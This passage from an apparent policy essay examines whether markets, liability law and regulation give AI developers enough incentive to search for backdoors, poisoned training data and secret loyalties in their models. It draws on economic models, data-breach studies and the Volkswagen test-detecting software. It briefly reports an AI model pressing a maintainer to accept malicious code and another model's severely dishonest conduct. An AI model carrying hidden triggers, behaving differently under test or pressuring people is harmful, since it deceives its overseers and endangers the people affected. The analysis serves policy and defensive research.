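- With total effort, the case mentioned earlier, everyone's work adds up. Moore and Anderson give software testing as an example, since each tester may find faults that the others missed. The search for defects in a widely used open-weight model works in much the same way.
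- With the weakest link, safety depends on whoever does least. If several contractors supply training data, one careless contractor can let poisoned documents in.
- With the best shot, only the greatest effort counts. A detection method is close to this, because once one team has a good tool, a worse one adds little.

Party i receives P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(F) is the chance that the system works, vᵢ is the value of a working system to that party, xᵢ is the party's effort and cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the parties' efforts, depending on the case.

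Suppose ten identical organisations would each lose $10 million if a shared model failed, and each $1 million of effort cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 63%. An organisation that considers only its own loss stops paying once the chance falls to 10%, because beyond that point another dollar of effort saves it less than a dollar. The others free-ride on its effort. Together, the ten stand to lose $100 million, so they should continue until the chance is 1%. If more organisations start using the model, the best level of effort rises but the actual level does not change.

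In the weakest-link case, safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. If the parties are identical, self-interest produces the right amount of effort, provided that each expects the others to do their part. Nobody can free-ride, because anyone who does less lowers safety for everyone, including themselves. If the parties differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all, so adding more parties tends to make the system less safe. This is a reason for a developer with many data suppliers to use fewer of them and check each one, though adding more testers helps.

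The right penalty also differs between the two cases. When reliability depends on total effort, Varian would make the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, here usually the developer, liable for everyone else's losses. When it depends on the weakest link, strict liability does not generally produce the right effort from everyone, so Varian recommends a negligence rule that sets a standard of care for each party.

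When safety depends on the total effort of two parties, having one act before the other can make the result less safe than if they acted at the same time, and never makes it safer, because the first can do nothing and leave the work to the second. A developer has this advantage when it releases a model with little testing, knowing that government institutes and volunteers will examine it anyway.

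### Races to release

A developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month could lose much more from an alarm than the cost of repair. In the table above, raising r to $100 million meant the developer would test only if it bore more than half of the harm. Bengio and colleagues also say that AI companies risk losing market share if they delay a release for more testing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, and each laboratory counts only its own share of that loss. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that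 surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and then worked out how strongly the laboratories must be competing to go that fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the model's measure of accumulated danger by 0.083. Impatience for profits and indifference to rivals' losses can explain why a laboratory would turn down a reduction of up to 0.0075, less than a tenth as much. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the market, but infers this by elimination from an assumed speed. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would fit the assumptions.

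Gan's model also holds safety work fixed, so it has no direct result about testing, but its result on restraint carries over reasonably well. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry benefits much less than if the same rule bound everyone. Likewise, a developer that tests alone risks its place in the market, but if every developer had to pass the same test before release, the delay would hurt each one less. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord provides for safety audits but leaves each company with as much to gain from going faster.

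Other models suggest that agreement is hardest to keep when the danger seems small. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. If the risk is low, they race, and no agreement to slow down lasts. At intermediate risk, either racing or joint restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers risks that are high compared with profits. Each firm then wants to stop if its rivals stop, but when it can't see clearly whether they have, it keeps going in the hope that they will give way. Testing is at least as hard to observe as a pause, since a rival can announce a test without saying how thoroughly it searched for defects.

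*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from a real company's decision, but the result suggests that the developer most tempted to skip a test may be the one in second or third place.

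Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. Trout observes that a developer that stopped its models from making things up would win customers, so rivals have a reason to spend on that problem. But a developer that prevents a rare disaster has no visible result to show customers. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of hurried safety evaluations, including some that companies finished only after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. The survey measures opinion and doesn't show how much more spending would be worthwhile. Most hidden defects are like rare disasters because customers never see a backdoor that a developer found through testing and removed.

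### When one firm builds the model and others sell it

Many models reach the public through deployers, and both they and the developer can spend money on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much each will spend when all of them maximise profit. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The game has four steps:

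1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. Accident costs fall as safety data increases, but each addition reduces them by less, following a curve with the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. The provider's data helps every firm, but it suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own data.

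Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The firm gains from that business, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the business only moves from one firm to another. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm gains 2.3 times as much from a cut in its costs as the industry does. If accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles, the firm's product ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

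That may still be too little. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which adds the benefit to consumers from lower prices and greater output. In the same five-firm example, the firms fall slightly short of that level, though they would exceed it if their products were more alike. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm of accidents to consumers, which Tsoy adds only in an appendix.

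The provider may spend too little on safety training because it pays before negotiating with its customers, and bargaining then gives it only part of what the training saves each firm. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately and nobody arranges a joint payment. If the provider has half of the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and has data that is moderately useful to the firms (0.5 on another of Tsoy's scales), it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This underinvestment isn't inevitable. With enough customers, the provider may do so much safety training that the firms add nothing of their own.

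In Tsoy's model, a careless provider does not make the final products less safe as long as the firms add some training. The firms make up the difference, at a higher total cost. That is plausible for bad legal advice, since a travel agency can collect examples of it and train the chatbot to stop. The agency can't make up for a provider's failure to search for backdoors in the same way, because it often lacks the necessary access and further training may leave a backdoor intact. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that decline predictably with more data. The paper is good evidence that competition can limit everyday faults, but it doesn't show that competition will lead companies to pay for finding hidden ones.

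Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces investment in safety, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or make firms give up the model. Dividing the existing liability between the provider and the firms changes only the fee, because the provider passes its share on to the firms.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion about standards in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They model one general-purpose developer and one specialist that adapts the developer's model. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and the two agree on how to divide that revenue before either invests. In their simplest example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the two share revenue equally, each contributes half of that safety level.

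Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before. When the two split revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so in the worst case safety falls by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of revenue in which both sides get something, some standard backfires.

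A standard for both firms works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles, and with equal shares each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not have kept to such an agreement on their own, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal seems to matter most. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the shares are already fixed when the developer invests, so it gets nothing for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the developer invests, so a developer that has done more of the work can charge for it. A regulator who wants to set standards for deployers alone should therefore find out how they pay for their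 models. For backdoors, such a standard would be a poor choice under either kind of contract, because deployers often can't search for them.

Both models also treat safety as a quantity everyone can see. The developer knows how safe its AI model is, the specialist knows what it is buying, and the regulator can tell a safety level of 0.49 from one of 0.5. But a hidden defect is unknown until somebody tests for it, and a regulator can enforce a standard only as precisely as the available tests can measure.

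## Checking whether customers already reward detection

In the previous section's example, the developer's decision to test depended on the share of the harm it bore itself. At 5%, it ignored even a free test, while at 20% it would have paid for one. Customers could impose much of that share by paying more for models whose developers had searched for hidden defects, or by abandoning developers whose models turned out to have them. The market might then need no remedy. There is little direct evidence about AI models, so the best guide is how customers have reacted to hidden failures in other industries.

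### Lemons and silver bullets

Akerlof's argument about used cars applies to AI models, except that a developer can choose how carefully to search for defects, while the owner of a used car can't change its quality. Suppose it costs a developer $5 million to supply a company with a customised model, or $8 million with a careful search. Buyers who could tell the two apart would pay $6 million for the model without the search and $10 million for the model with it. The search is worth doing because it adds $4 million of value and costs $3 million.

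Now suppose that four developers in ten search carefully and buyers can't tell which. A buyer will pay no more than the average value, 0.4 × $10 million + 0.6 × $6 million = $7.6 million. The careful developers lose $400,000 on every sale, so they stop searching or leave the market, and the price falls to $6 million. The problem would remain even if all ten started out searching. The price could reach $10 million, but any developer could then save $3 million per sale by stopping, and no buyer would notice.

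In this story the seller knows what it is selling, but Grigg (2008) argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security usually don't. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it will stop a burglar. Hiring a burglar to break in would show only what that burglar can do, and the next one will look for gaps that the test missed. Grigg calls such products silver bullets, a software engineering term for a remedy that people promote without a good way to show that it works.

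Grigg's arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. If attacks cost C on average and happen with probability p, a product that cuts their cost by a share S and their probability by a share s is worth

Cp(S + s − sS)

The test in the earlier example removed 60% of the risk, preventing $12 million of expected harm. A test that removed 5% would prevent only $1 million. If neither the buyer nor the seller knows which of these tests is being sold, they have no sound basis for a price.

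Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of the product. The table applies the same scheme to AI models.

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Seller knows | Ordinary goods: a model's price and speed | Lemons: how long the developer searched, or whose model is inside a product |
| Seller does not know | "Limes", Grigg's name for markets like insurance: how the customer will use the model | Silver bullets: whether somebody has poisoned the training data |

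A developer that cannot rule out a backdoor therefore belongs in both right-hand boxes. It knows how thoroughly it searched, which buyers don't, but it doesn't know whether the model is sound. The exception is a secret loyalty planted on an executive's orders, because someone at the company knows what is wrong.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. In a lemons market, making sellers reveal what they know may be enough. But if a developer revealed everything it knew about a possible backdoor, its customers might still not know whether the backdoor exists. Better tests would help both developers and customers more than disclosure would.

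Sellers might also prove quality indirectly. Grigg borrows an idea from the economist Michael Spence, who argued that employers can learn something about applicants from a degree even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able students find it easier to earn. A clean test result works in the same way only if sound models pass more easily than defective ones. If a test can't detect a backdoor, models with the backdoor pass as easily as sound ones, so buyers can't learn from a seal based on that test whether a model has it.

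When nobody can measure how well security products work, Grigg expects firms to choose them to avoid blame. Suppose three firms each use a different product and one firm is attacked. The other two can say they were safe because they used something else. To avoid being embarrassed this way, each firm adopts all three products. A firm then gains little by trying a fourth, because its rivals can either ridicule the move or pay to copy it. The three products become "best practice" whether or not they work.

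AI developers could settle into the same pattern. A developer that runs the same tests as its rivals can point to them after a failure, while one that tries a new detector pays for it alone and may find something it then has to explain. Grigg supports the theory mainly with anecdotes, but a later survey fits it. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) reports that in research funded by Microsoft and the security firm RSA, nearly all companies rated their controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

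### How shoppers reacted to data breaches

In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card details from Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain in the United States. They had used software hidden on the tills to steal 56 million card numbers over several months, apparently without the company noticing. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) checked whether customers went elsewhere.

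Hydari and colleagues obtained data from one of the largest American banks on debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, nine of them before the news. The news affected every store, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where a Lowe's was close by.

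They found no such difference. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, and it stayed statistically indistinguishable from zero when they varied the three-mile limit from one to six miles or analyzed stores with high and low sales separately.

The margin of error on sales is wide enough to allow for a fall of about 16% at the stores near a Lowe's relative to the others. The estimate for visits is tighter and rules out a relative fall of much more than 5%. The method measures only the difference between the two groups, so it would miss a fall of the same size at all stores.

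When Home Depot warned investors about the breach, it listed the costs of lawsuits and repairs but did not mention losing customers. Hydari and colleagues add that criminals had used a related program against the retailer Target a year earlier, and that Target's public troubles apparently did not lead Home Depot to improve its security.

Other researchers do find losses, but most are short-lived. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* covers several breaches in India. After one at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash payments, but the gap disappeared within three months. The effects of breaches at a bank and an online grocer were weaker. Some of the 9% drop may not reflect lost sales, since customers who no longer trust the platform with their card details can still pay in cash.

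*Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) studied a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) studied a retailer after criminals took the details of only some of its customers, so it had a better comparison group than was available for Home Depot. The affected customers spent significantly less afterwards than the others did. But they also moved to the retailer's other sales channels, which the breach had not affected, and loyal customers were more forgiving.

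These studies suggest that customers punish security failures, but lightly and for a few months at most. Customers of AI companies might be harsher, since a business can often switch models more easily than a household can find another hardware store. But every customer in these studies could learn of the failure from the news, while the victims of a model that slants its advice may never find out.

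### What buyers of open-weight models look for

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen concluded that companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and performed close to the best available. In an earlier letter to Airbnb, the committees quoted its chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen model because it was "fast and cheap" (House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee, 2026).

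These uses are substantial. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one of Airbnb's customised Qwen models helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

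Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A customer who pays nothing can't reward a more careful search with a higher price or threaten to withhold payment after a failure, though the developer may still care about its reputation. Free adoption is widespread. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face.

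Cursor's customers knew even less. Anysphere had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere was both a buyer and a seller of models. Its customers could not have asked for tests of a base model they did not know it used, so they were in a lemons market regardless of what Anysphere knew about possible backdoors.

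The committees also give an example of a defect that a buyer might easily miss. Bot Mutiny reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that tried such a model on its usual programming tasks would have no reason to mention those topics. The buyer faces the same risk whether somebody planted the behaviour or it arose by accident in training.

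In an interview for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says that companies will always ignore security to cut their initial costs. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The House committees reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records, so the buyers tested something, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But a backdoor, unlike a server's location, isn't visible to buyers. Their choice between Qwen and a more expensive American model also doesn't show what they would pay for a thorough search, because an American model can have hidden defects too.

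The chairmen also picked the three companies as illustrations, and they want Washington to support American open-weight models. Their report is therefore better evidence of why these companies made their choices than of how typical the companies are.

### What developers, governments and grant-makers spend

If the market worked well, developers would already be spending heavily on detection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows some signs of effort. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, while OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also asked companies six questions about outside testing before release and nine about their safety practices and teams. The grades rank developers, but they do not measure how many people search for backdoors or how much computing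 time those people get.

Public bodies and grant-makers have announced specific sums. The British government gave the taskforce that later became AISI £100 million in 2023, and in July 2025 AISI announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, one of which covered backdoors and similar stress tests. An even split would have given that area about $1.9 million.

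None of these sums separates out spending on detecting hidden defects, and none includes what developers spend on it themselves, so they don't show whether the industry spends enough. Even a reliable total wouldn't show that, because the answer depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

The Volkswagen scandal shows that a test can cost far less than the loss it exposes. From about 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit during the test but switched off much of the emissions controls on the road, where the cars polluted far more.

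The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University about $50,000 to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The group had hoped to show that diesel cars built for America's strict rules were clean, and then argue for stricter rules in Europe. It had not suspected fraud. The team presented its results in 2014, California regulators followed up, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the cheating, which involved about 11 million cars worldwide.

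The affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, roughly 600,000 times the price of the study. That ratio overstates the value of testing because it leaves out all the road tests that found nothing wrong. But even if only one test in a thousand had exposed a fraud of this size, the thousand tests would have cost $50 million, a small fraction of Volkswagen's losses.

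Still, nobody ran the test that caught it for several years. Drivers had little reason to, since other people breathed the fumes. The university team earned its fee and some fame, but no share of the billions Volkswagen later paid. The heaviest costs came from regulators, courts and the settlements they produced, not from customers. In 2016, the first full year after the scandal broke, the Volkswagen group sold about 10.3 million vehicles, more than any other carmaker.

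A tester of AI models would have a harder job than the West Virginia team, which knew what to measure and had a legal limit to compare it with. A tester can't simply run a model until an unknown trigger turns up. The closest equivalent to a road test is monitoring the model in real use, which usually only the developer and the deployer can do. Volkswagen's managers and engineers knew about the software, so the case is more like a defect planted by insiders than a poisoned training set that fools the developer too.

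### How much reputation can do

One can reasonably argue that developers need no further incentive to look for hidden defects. A large developer has a lot to lose from a scandal, and it sells to banks, hospitals and governments that can ask for evidence of testing before they sign a contract. Developers also publish work that makes them look bad in the short run. Microsoft disclosed the limitations of its backdoor scanner when it released the tool, and Anthropic described its model's conduct in the July incident as severely dishonest. These disclosures suggest that customers and the public care at least a little.

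The breach studies allow a rough estimate of what a scandal might cost a developer. Suppose its sales fell by 9%, the largest effect in the Indian study, and recovered steadily over three months. It would lose about 1.1% of a year's sales. In the previous section's example, the developer needed to lose about $185 million from the defect before it would act on an alarm, and about $350 million before it would pay for the test. If every lost sale counted as lost profit, it would need annual sales of about $16 billion to lose the first amount and $31 billion to lose the second. So for the largest developers, the fear of losing customers could be enough to justify the test.

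That estimate assumes that the defect comes to light and that people trace it to the developer. If this happened only one time in four, the developer would need annual sales of about $125 billion before the test was worth paying for. The penalty also depends on the developer's sales and may hardly grow with the harm. A defect that did $20 billion of damage instead of $2 billion might cost the developer little more in lost sales if most of the victims weren't its customers. Customers might react more strongly to an AI scandal than to a stolen card number, and a scandal that ended a developer's business with governments could change these figures completely.

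According to the Foster School of Business' *The Dark Side of Big Data*, when a firm suffers a small data breach, its closest competitor loses on average half as large a share of its market value as the breached firm does. If the same holds for AI, part of the damage from a careless developer's scandal falls on careful ones, which weakens the reward for being careful. A major breach, however, can sharply raise rivals' share prices. If that also holds for AI, companies would have a motive to look for serious defects in one another's models. They have the skills to do it, but they lack access to the parameters of closed models.

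Supporters of the market can also point to the payment card industry, which wrote its own security standard for shops that accept cards. Hydari and colleagues reply that American law had already made banks and card companies responsible for many disputed payments, so the industry was protecting its own money. If they are right, the standard shows what firms do when they bear the loss, but is little evidence of what they do when only their reputation is at stake.

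Banerjee and Aarne write that a secure AI system must be available when customers want it, keep confidential information secret, and be free of hidden tampering. Availability gets plenty of attention because an outage immediately costs the developer revenue. Protection against theft of a model's parameters is getting more. They think tampering gets too little, even though companies have similar reputational reasons to prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that market incentives alone will pay for the necessary research. Their view is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the breach studies, in which firms respond to failures that their own customers notice.

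Market discipline is therefore likely to work best for small, frequent harms to a developer's own customers, such as invented answers or a coding agent that deletes files. It is weaker when an assistant occasionally writes insecure code. The customer is still harmed, but may discover the flaw months later and blame its own programmers.

Customer pressure leaves out most of the defects that are hardest to find, such as backdoors that do all their damage at once and secret loyalties that nobody recognises. Some victims are also not customers. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code had not bought anything from Anthropic, so had no business to take elsewhere.

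## Deciding who pays when a hidden defect does harm

Liability law can cover harms that customers never punish, because a stranger whom a model injures can sue the company behind it. In the running example, a developer tests for a hidden defect once it bears about 17.6% of the harm, so a court that made it pay for all the harm would give it enough reason to test. How much it pays depends on whom the law holds responsible, what a victim must prove, which excuses a court accepts, and whether the developer has the money.

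### Developer, deployer or user

Legal theorists have long held that a loss should fall on the party that can best manage the risk, as Anderson and Moore note. Users see only a model's answers, so making them bear the loss does little to uncover backdoors. They still bear it whenever nobody can sue. The harder choice is between the developer and the deployer.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses that choice for ordinary AI errors. In its model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one, with advice from an AI system. With probability ρ, the advice is based on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is random and has a 50% chance of being right, so the advice is right (1 + ρ)/2 of the time overall. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the expert can't see how much it has spent. The expert can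 also pay to check whether a piece of advice is a hallucination, meaning a confident answer that isn't based on sound information.

If the expert is liable, they make the right decisions about treatment and when to check, but the developer has no reason to improve its product. Making the developer liable leads it to invest in accuracy, but distorts the expert's incentive to check because someone else pays for mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only where liability leads them to check and checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough without checking, the developer should pay. They also consider a rule under which the expert escapes liability only by having supervised the AI. This leaves even fewer cases in which the expert alone should pay, but it requires a court to be able to verify the supervision.

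A doctor can check whether a study cited by a chatbot exists, but a company that deploys a closed model has no similar way to check it for a backdoor. Making the deployer liable would therefore lead to very little checking, and the only good reason to make it liable is to encourage checking. With an open-weight model, the deployer has the files and can run a scanner, while the developer may be abroad with few assets that a local court could seize. There is a decent case for making a company like Airbnb liable for harm caused by hidden defects in the free Chinese models it builds into its service.

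The law's choice of who pays may matter even though companies can shift the loss by contract. A deployer can't observe how hard a developer searched for hidden defects, so two results that might suggest otherwise don't carry over. Tsoy found that dividing liability between a provider and its customers changes only the fee, but in that model everyone can see how safe the product is. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Hay and Spier that making users solely liable works if they can pay in full and can observe what the manufacturer spends on safety.

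A customer could, however, ask the developer to promise protection if a hidden defect does harm. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a company to invest more in avoiding the problem. If a developer refused to make a similar promise about backdoors, customers would have some reason to doubt that its models are free of them.

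### Negligence or strict liability

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer took too little care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the model caused the harm. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants strict liability for advanced AI, as there is for blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, with qualifications. The two American law professors disagree largely about what a court would ask.

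Weil thinks a negligence rule would demand too little of developers. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a developer that ran all the standard evaluations would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes find it negligent to sell a product at all. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

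Early lawsuits suggest that negligence puts testing at the centre of a case. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. In the cases Ramakrishnan reviewed, every developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour.

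Judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the running example, the test costs $1 million and its alarms cost another $1.11 million on average, but testing prevents $12 million of expected harm, so a court with these figures would call a developer careless for skipping it. A developer that tests and acts on the alarms then owes nothing for defects the test missed. One that doesn't test may have to pay for all the harm, including harm the test would not have prevented. A developer therefore tests once its share of the full $20 million exceeds about 10.6%, or $2.11 million, the combined cost of the test and its alarms.

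| Rule | Share of the harm at which the developer tests |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | 17.6% |
| Negligence, and victims need not prove that the test would have caught the defect | 10.6% |
| Negligence, with damages cut to the 60% of harm the test would have prevented | 17.6% |
| Negligence, but courts do not expect the test | Never |
| Liability only for defects the developer knew about | Never, even if the test is free |

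So negligence can encourage testing more than strict liability does, as long as courts expect the test. But the result depends heavily on how courts handle causation. A victim in a civil case normally has to show that the test would more likely than not have caught the defect. The victim therefore recovers everything if the test catches 60% of defects, but a strict court would award nothing if it catches 40%, even though the developer was just as careless. Many current tests catch less than half of defects. In the AuditBench experiments, the investigating agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest models. A developer could skip such a test knowing that no victim could prove it would have helped.

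Weil sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often relaxed the burden of proof when it would stop a whole class of deserving victims from winning, as they did with cancers caused by asbestos. In a 1998 case, the American judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was wrongful because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, that was enough to find that the act caused it. A court that applied this rule to a skipped test would fall under the second row of the table. We don't yet know whether courts will do so for AI.

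Ramakrishnan also proposes making it easier for victims to prove negligence. If a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as stealing or urging someone to commit suicide, that alone should let a jury find the developer negligent. The developer could still defend itself with evidence of the care it took, so it would have a reason to test its models and keep records. Victims would also not have to search for expert witnesses, who are scarce because many outside specialists used to work for the large developers and some evaluators need the developers' goodwill to get access to their models.

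Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that AI benefits many people who never pay the developer. A company that must pay for every harm but can't charge for every benefit may withhold useful abilities. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly, but Ramakrishnan thinks no government could target such subsidies finely enough. The argument against strict liability seems weaker for hidden defects than for misuse, since removing a backdoor doesn't take away any useful ability. It still partly applies, because a developer that can't find the backdoors in its models can limit its liability only by releasing less.

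### When it pays not to know

The last row of the table is an extreme case, but milder versions are common. A victim's lawyer can use a company's test records to show that the product was capable of the harm and that the company knew. Proof that it knew can lead to punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss to punish the company. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reasons not to investigate their products. Regulators make many other industries test their products anyway, but AI developers have had few such obligations.

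Strict liability doesn't solve this problem. Victims no longer have to prove that the company was careless, but they must still prove what caused the harm, so evidence of causation becomes even more valuable to them and more dangerous to the company. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. If the developer offers the model through an online service, its logs may show who did what. If it publishes the parameters, victims will struggle to prove which model the attackers used. Publishing the parameters is therefore safer for the developer in court, even though it is the riskier way to release the model. Under negligence, the developer also has to worry that a jury will find that choice careless, but strict liability removes this deterrent.

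A related excuse is the "state of the art" defence, under which a producer isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. The European Union allows it. In 1997 the EU's top court held that the defence depends on the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, rather than on what the producer knew or what its industry usually did. So a developer can't plead ignorance if a published method would have found the defect.

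The developer can, however, argue that nobody could have known about the defect. When Microsoft published its backdoor scanner, it made that argument harder for every developer to use, including itself. A developer that never funds detection research keeps the argument available for longer. For backdoors that no efficient test can find, such as those in Goldwasser's proofs, it might always be available.

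A duty to test changes this by making failure to test a breach. The law could, for instance, give the state-of-the-art defence only to developers that ran specified tests and acted on the results. In the example, this has the same effect as the more demanding version of negligence, and the developer tests at a share of 10.6%.

Ramakrishnan suggests several other versions for legislatures to consider. A developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such evaluators. Another version would add penalties if the developer had not used a precaution that a comparable rival did. This would spread a good test quickly, but it could also encourage the herd behaviour Grigg described, in which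 firms adopt the same products to avoid blame.

The extra damages need not be large. Suppose courts apply strict liability but victims trace only one harm in seven. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $2.86 million. One that tests expects to pay $3.25 million, made up of $1.14 million for the defects the test misses and $2.11 million for the test and its alarms. Raising damages by about 14% for developers that had not tested would make testing the less expensive choice. If victims could trace only one harm in twenty, developers that had not tested would have to pay about two and a half times the harm, and courts would have to treat ignoring an alarm like failing to test.

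The weakness of all these rules is that the developer does only what the law lists. In the example, a better test that found 90% of defects would be worth $5.9 million more to society, but a developer already protected from liability by the listed test would gain nothing from the better one. Strict liability without a defence does better here, because the developer still pays for the harm caused by defects its tests miss.

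### What happened when banks and shops had to pay

Payment fraud offers the best evidence on whether shifting a loss changes behaviour. Under American law, a customer who reports a stolen bank card within two business days can lose at most $50. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, an American bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually reply that their system was secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. In 1994 magistrates convicted a policeman of attempted fraud after he disputed about £460 of withdrawals, and a higher court cleared him two years later.

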